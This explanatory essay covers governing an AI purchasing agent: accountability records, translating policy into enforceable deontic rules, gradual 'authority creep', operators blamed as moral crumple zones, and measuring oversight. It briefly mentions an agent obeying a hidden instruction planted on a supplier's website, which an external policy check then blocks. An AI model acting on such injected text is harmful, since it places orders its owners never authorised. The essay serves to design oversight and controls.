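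The system counts a manager's click on the approval screen as a decision and stores the manager's name, the order number and the time. That record satisfies a rule that a person must approve large orders, but not one that requires meaningful human involvement, as UK law does for certain automated decisions about people. To meet the second rule, the firm would have to show what the manager saw before clicking. Shi and DiFranzo point out that reviewers may see only a summary written by the agent they are supposed to check, and that a request which appears after payment "records consent too late". Engineers can fairly easily save a copy of each screen from the start, which matters because the firm can't recreate an unsaved screen two years later.

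A log provides accountability only if someone uses it to question the people responsible, though engineers often treat the log itself as the firm's accountability. The log may also be inaccurate if the agent uses a buyer's login. JPMorgan Chase, in comments to the Financial Stability Board, an international body that monitors the financial system, recommends making agents' actions attributable and distinguishable in the records. TechFinitive compares an entry that records only which agent changed a setting with one that also records who delegated the authority, which version of the policy applied and which department owned the process. With the longer entry, a forum that later wants to question the people behind an action knows where to start.

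The owner field probably contains "Head of Purchasing". This assigns accountability to a job title, so the entry can stay correct when someone new takes the job. Svoboda defines the accountable owner as the role or function that accepted the risk of letting the agent act. A regulator might instead require a person who can explain the arrangement and change it. The firm would then need to find out whether its head of purchasing knew about the agent and could lower its limit without asking the IT department. The firm could easily add a name to the field later, but it couldn't honestly record that someone had accepted the risk if nobody consciously did so at the time.

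### Turning a policy into a rule

These components can apply a policy only after someone has translated it. Koch (2026), in *From Governance Norms to Enforceable Controls*, proposes a method for this and tries it on an imaginary procurement agent much like the firm's. Each control becomes a list of seven items:

κ = ⟨a, x, r, φ, δ, ε, o⟩

Here a is whoever acts, x is the type of action, r is the resource it affects and φ is the condition to check. The decision δ may be to allow, refuse, rewrite, escalate or only log the action. The control must produce evidence ε and have an accountable owner o. For example, the policy "only approved vendors may receive purchase orders" becomes a check that the vendor is on a list before the agent creates the order. The evidence is a signed record of the result, and the owner is the procurement department.

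Koch thinks only some policies should become automatic checks. The best suited are rules that software can apply before the action, using observable facts and little judgement, where a mistake would be hard to undo. A rule requiring human approval above 5,000 euros easily meets these criteria. A requirement that supplier rankings be "fair, explainable, and contestable" does not, so Koch leaves it to the design of the ranking, periodic audits and human review. The method is an untested proposal, but it does force a designer to notice when no owner has been named.

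Deontic logic is the logic of what someone may, must and must not do. In *Deontic Policies for Runtime Governance of Agentic AI Systems*, Joshi, Finin and colleagues (2026) argue that two common policy languages, Rego and Cedar, can permit or refuse an action but have no built-in way to express a duty that follows from permitting it. In one of their examples, an agent may install software on a company's machine but must then notify the company's chief information security officer.

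The purchasing firm could write its policy in the same form:

| Type of rule | Content |
|---|---|
| Permission | The agent may order a part that the workshop still uses. |
| Prohibition | The agent may not place an order above 5,000 euros. |
| Exception | The agent may order a part that the workshop still uses at any price, if a director has signed an approval for that order. |
| Obligation | After placing a permitted order, the agent must telephone the duty manager within one minute. |
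| Priority | The exception overrides the prohibition, and the prohibition overrides the ordinary permission. |
| Default | The software refuses anything that no rule permits. |

The order for the obsolete part fails both because the workshop no longer uses the part and because it costs 8,000 euros. An order for 300 euros' worth of filters goes through, and the agent has to call the manager. A 7,000-euro pump that nobody has approved is permitted because it is a part in use, and prohibited because it is too expensive. Without the line on priority, the result might depend on which rule the software read first. If a director signs for the pump, the exception applies and so does the duty to call.

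The manager will soon tire of calls about filters. Joshi and colleagues address this with a dispensation, a rule that waives an obligation in stated circumstances. Here, it could waive the call for orders below 500 euros.

In their prototype, the rules sit in a separate program outside the language model. Other software intercepts each request, reduces it to an actor, an action and a resource, and sends it to the program for a decision. An agent that follows a hidden instruction on a supplier's website can still request a forbidden order, but the request fails. Each decision took less than 10 milliseconds in preliminary tests, so speed is unlikely to be an obstacle. However, the prototype only simulates the check on signed approvals.

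Software can enforce prohibitions more reliably than obligations. It can always record that the agent has a duty to call, but the agent still has to make the call. If the agent misses the deadline, the software raises an alarm. That may be enough for a report due in 15 days. But when there are only ten minutes to cancel an order, an alarm is of little use if it goes to the manager the agent failed to wake. The firm would do better to have the telephone system place the call automatically, or to hold the order until someone answers.

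Koch calls the risk of changing a policy's meaning in translation a problem of "policy fidelity". Joshi and colleagues' longest example shows how easily this happens. They describe a payments agent that needs treasury approval for high-value payments and must report any permitted payment above a regulatory threshold. But the printed rules permit payments only with treasury approval, whatever the amount, and the default is to refuse, so the agent could not pay a 20-dollar invoice by itself. The rules also require it to report every permitted payment, with no threshold. The example is deliberately small and a fuller policy could fix both problems, but a reader who checked only the description would have approved rules that do something else.

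### How limits grow until nobody has chosen them

Even a system that starts out faithful to its governing definitions can drift from them. Joshi and colleagues call the step-by-step relaxing of an agent's limits "authority creep." Their account comes from Saxena's *Agentic AI Governance Lessons from Financial Services*, which describes payments agents that at first flagged anomalies and waited for a person to act. Companies dropped some confirmations because the system was reliable, raised its thresholds because the business case was clear, and connected it to more services because someone had approved a new use. Eventually they had a high-risk system under controls designed 18 months earlier for a cautious pilot. Saxena writes that no one had made a bad decision, and that no one had decided on this outcome at all.

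The account draws on conversations with banks and payment networks, none of which Saxena names, and the institute that published it offers a tool for classifying agents' risks. It doesn't show how common the problem is. But the mechanism is easy to reproduce. Suppose the firm lets its agent order without approval up to 1,000 euros, and raises the figure by 20 per cent every quarter because nothing has gone wrong. After two years it is:

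1,000 × 1.2⁸ ≈ 4,300 euros

Eight people may each have approved a modest increase, and perhaps none of them would have approved 4,300 euros if asked at the start.

Joshi and colleagues propose making the threshold part of the policy, so that raising it requires authorisation and leaves a record. Their software stores a digital fingerprint of the policy with every verdict, so an investigator can find out which rules applied that night. The proposal would help establish who approved each increase, but it would not by itself stop the increases from adding up, since all eight could be properly authorised.

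The payments example also has a gap. The printed rule tests whether a payment carries the label "high-value transaction", but the software that reads the agent's request attaches that label. If the threshold for "high-value" is set in that software, an engineer could raise the threshold without changing the policy.

Saxena's remedy is to reclassify a system's risk whenever its authority, tools or access to data change materially. The difficulty is defining "materially". If the firm reviews only increases of more than 25 per cent, a series of 20 per cent increases never triggers a review. The firm should compare each new limit with the limit at the last full review. The second increase would then bring the total to 44 per cent, and someone would have to decide whether to let the limit keep rising.

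### The person who takes the blame

Raising the agent's limit also changes the duty manager's job, even if the job description stays the same. If the head of purchasing doubles the limit to 20,000 euros a month, the manager may have twice as much to catch in the same ten-minute windows, and more to answer for when he or she misses something. A firm therefore has to assign authority, intervention and accountability together, because a change to one can make the others unreasonable.

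The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish (2019) argues in *Moral Crumple Zones* that a person in an automated system can absorb the blame for a failure, much as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash. The crumple zone protects the driver, but blaming the person protects the technology and whoever built it. The person at the controls is held accountable despite having little real power to intervene.

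Her first case is the 1979 partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. A relief valve jammed open and cooling water drained away. The control room had no direct indicator of the water level in the steam generator tank, so operators inferred it from another tank, which stayed full. Thinking there was too much water, they shut off the emergency pumps. Managers had known for weeks about problems with the clogged pipe that set off the accident. Less than two weeks after the accident, the Los Angeles Times blamed "human error" in a headline. The press used the phrase to mean error by the operators, not by the people who had designed the control room.

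In 2009, Air France Flight 447 crashed into the Atlantic and killed all 228 people on board. Ice had blocked the airspeed sensors, and the autopilot handed control to two junior pilots who had spent most of their careers monitoring automated aircraft. One of them raised the nose, which is the wrong response to a stall. The plane's angle became so extreme that the computer rejected the reading and the stall warning stopped. Whenever a pilot began to correct the angle, the warning started again. Airbus had begun to replace sensors of this type, but not on that plane. American news reports focused on the pilots' confusion. Under American regulations, the pilot in command is "directly responsible" for the aircraft, however much of the flying the computer does.

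The third case is the least clear. In March 2018, a self-driving Uber test car in Tempe, Arizona, killed a woman who was crossing the road with her bicycle. The software had failed to recognise her as a pedestrian, and the Volvo's own emergency braking was off because Uber's system was in control. Within days, the local police chief said that Uber was probably not at fault and that the safety driver might face charges. Prosecutors charged the driver with negligent homicide in 2020. DW's *Safety driver charged in fatal Uber crash* (2020) reports that American crash investigators had already named her failure as the main cause. She denied using her phone. NHPR's *Backup driver of an autonomous Uber pleads guilty to endangerment* (2023) reports that she pleaded guilty to the lesser charge of endangerment and received three years of supervised probation.

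The driver had a brake pedal, and watching the road was her job. If the investigators were right, she deserved some of the blame, and calling her only a crumple zone would be too generous. But Uber had given her the kind of monitoring task that people do badly, and had switched off a system that might have made up for a lapse. Elish's argument is strongest as a claim about how much blame each party receives, since a person can be at fault and still be blamed for other people's decisions.

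Operators don't always get the blame. In the 1980s, the Therac-25 radiation machine gave patients massive overdoses because of a software error, and newspapers blamed the computer. Elish notes that the accidents became public only after months of inquiries, and that the technicians could not have seen the fault. She expects operators to become crumple zones mainly after sudden, highly publicised accidents, before anyone has had time to investigate.

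The duty manager could easily become one. The approval screen makes this more likely because it produces a record with the manager's name on it. Elish describes a similar arrangement that Tesla proposed in 2015, in which the driver would click the turn signal to "sign off" on a lane change the car had already chosen.

There are other ways to separate the three. In the purchasing firm, they might look like this:

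| Person | What they have | What is missing | Likely result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Duty manager | Accountability for bad orders | Enough time to stop them | The manager takes the blame for the firm's design |
| Sales director | Authority to raise the agent's limit | Any duty to explain the resulting purchases | The limit keeps rising |
| Software vendor | Power to switch the agent off | Any duty to explain this to the firm | The warehouse runs out of filters during a dispute over fees |
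| Night guard | Access to the stop button | Authority to use it | The guard watches the orders go out and calls someone |

The firm can fix most of these problems without new technology. It could make the sales director explain large purchases to the finance director, or give the guard written permission to press the button and promise not to punish a false alarm. It should either give the duty manager a louder alert or hold the operations director who chose the silent one accountable instead.

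### Following one order from permission to remedy

Shi and DiFranzo's "action path" is a test for finding such breaks. It follows a single consequential action through seven stages and asks whether they connect. A company may have logging, human review and a complaints form, but the log may omit the order the complaint is about, or the review may come after the payment. Here are the seven questions, slightly simplified, with answers for the obsolete part:

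| Stage | Question | The 02:14 order |
|---|---|---|
| Permission | Who authorised what? | The head of purchasing allowed 10,000 euros a month but did not mention obsolete parts |
| Action | Which step had the consequence? | The order for 8,000 euros' worth of parts |
| Trace | What evidence connects the request to the effect? | The log has every step, but not the reason for the limit |
| Checkpoint | Where could someone still stop it? | Nowhere before the order, and for ten minutes after it |
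| Validation | What independent evidence checked it? | The payment service checked the sum, and nothing checked the part |
| Recovery | How can someone repair the effect? | By cancelling before 02:24, and afterwards only by reselling or returning the parts |
| Contestation | How can an affected person get a review? | The firm has named nobody to hear a complaint |

The first failure is at the permission stage, so a better alert would have treated only a later symptom. The last stage, which may seem excessive for warehouse parts, matters much more for a recruitment agent, because the applicant it rejects never gave it permission for anything, can't see its log and may not know an agent was involved. Shi and DiFranzo suggest giving each action a reference number that people outside the company can use to challenge it.

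They also looked for these stages in 63 public documents about agents, mostly research papers. Forty clearly described the agent's tools and 37 clearly described its records. Only six clearly placed a checkpoint before a consequential action, four described an independent check, two described recovery and one described a way to contest the result. One person did most of the coding, the sample was not random, and researchers have little reason to describe a complaints procedure in a paper, so the figures don't show that companies lack these controls. An engineer who learns from the public literature will still find many more examples of logs than of remedies.

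### Building before the definitions are settled

The firm can't predict which definitions a court or regulator will adopt, but it can make a change of definition cheaper.

A system's log should record facts instead of verdicts. An entry that reads "human oversight: yes" is useless once the meaning of oversight changes. If the log shows that an alert was sent at 02:15, cancellation closed at 02:24 and the alert was opened at 02:31, anyone can apply their own definition later. The drawback is that somebody has to interpret the times. Managers like a dashboard with a green light, and the software behind it needs a definition of oversight. The firm can calculate the dashboard status from the recorded facts, as long as it also keeps those facts.

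Definitions should also be easy to change. If the payment service, the approval screen and the alert software each define a "large order" as 5,000 euros, an engineer who changes the figure will probably miss one. Keeping the definition in a single policy that all three consult avoids this. Joshi and colleagues follow an old idea in computer security by writing the policy separately from the software that enforces it. The firm then depends on one more program, which can stop all purchases if it fails. It also needs people who understand both the policy and the logic, and Joshi and colleagues admit that they are scarce. The firm should require a second signature to raise the limit, since this setup also makes raising it easier.

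To answer questions under rival definitions, the firm needs to log more than it would for debugging. For an order like the one at 02:14, that means at least:

- the grant and the version of the policy in force, in case authority means permission;
- the instruction and its stated purpose, in case authority means what the firm wanted;
- the times of the alert, the response and the supplier's deadline, in case intervention requires a real chance to act;
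- what the approval screen displayed, in case a click isn't enough;
- who accepted the risk and why, in case someone must justify the arrangement.

Much of this is information about employees. To prove that the manager had a fair chance to respond, the firm could record when the manager unlocked their phone, how long the alert stayed on the screen and perhaps where the manager was, which would be surveillance of someone at home at night. Chappidi, Cobbe and colleagues (2025) argue in *Accountability Capture* that keeping records for accountability changes the work it documents, because people reorganise what they do to make it recordable. Their survey of 100 practitioners found evidence that employees resist such practices. A manager who knows that the firm times every review may leave each screen open for exactly a minute.

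The firm should therefore record only items that would help to resolve a dispute it can identify. The times of the alert and the response are probably worth keeping. The firm doesn't need to record the manager's location, because a night-time drill would provide better evidence about whether people can respond. Shi and DiFranzo recommend limiting who can see each part of a record and how long the firm keeps it. Deleting records early is also risky, because a supplier may sue after the firm has erased the evidence.

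The firm can write down its chosen reading in an afternoon. One page could state that, from 1 January, the firm treats an order as authorised only if it is within the limit and for a part still in use. It could also state that a cancelled order counts as an intervention but an automatic refusal doesn't, and that the finance director will review both choices in June. The page should give the reasons for these choices and mention the readings the firm rejected. Lawyers may worry that an opponent will quote the page in court, which does sometimes happen. But without it, the firm would have to explain its choices from memory, and engineers who join later would make different ones.

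Finally, the firm can keep its hard cases as tests. These would include the obsolete part, two 4,000-euro orders that avoid a 5,000-euro limit, a grant that someone revokes while an order is in progress, and a manager who sleeps through an alert. Each test records the facts and the expected result under the firm's current reading. If a regulator later decides that sleeping through an alert means nobody could intervene, the engineers change the policy, rerun the tests and see which results differ. Tests that involve the agent itself need many runs because, unlike rules, the agent may not give the same answer every time. People also have to agree on the expected results, and arguing about them may be the most useful part, because it happens before a supplier has billed the firm for a disputed order.

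### Why the number of interventions says little

Firms like to measure oversight by counting interventions, because stop buttons and approval screens record them automatically. Koch recommends two other measures from statistics: precision, the share of blocked actions that were harmful, and recall, the share of harmful actions that were blocked.

Suppose the manager stops 50 orders in January and 12 in February. Two different stories fit these counts:

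| | Orders stopped | Useless orders among them | All useless orders the agent attempted | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| January | 50 | 10 | 20 | 20% | 50% |
| February, after the firm improved the agent and the alerts | 12 | 9 | 10 | 75% | 90% |
| February, after the manager stopped reading most alerts | 12 | 2 | 20 | 17% | 10% |

A director who saw only the counts could not tell the two Februaries apart. Setting a target would make matters worse, because a manager who had to stop at least 30 orders a month could do so by cancelling filters the warehouse needs.

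The number of interventions also depends on how the firm defines the term. If it includes automatic refusals by the payment service, the total might rise from 12 to several hundred without any change in what people do. Two companies that publish their intervention rates may therefore be counting different things.

Recall is harder to calculate than a count of interventions because the firm has to find the useless orders that nobody stopped. It could check a random sample of completed orders or plant some fake ones. Shi and DiFranzo also suggest distinguishing among a control that a company has documented, one that researchers have seen operating, and one that changed an outcome. An attempt to cancel the obsolete parts at 02:30 would have been documented and observed, and would have counted as an intervention, but the parts would still have arrived.
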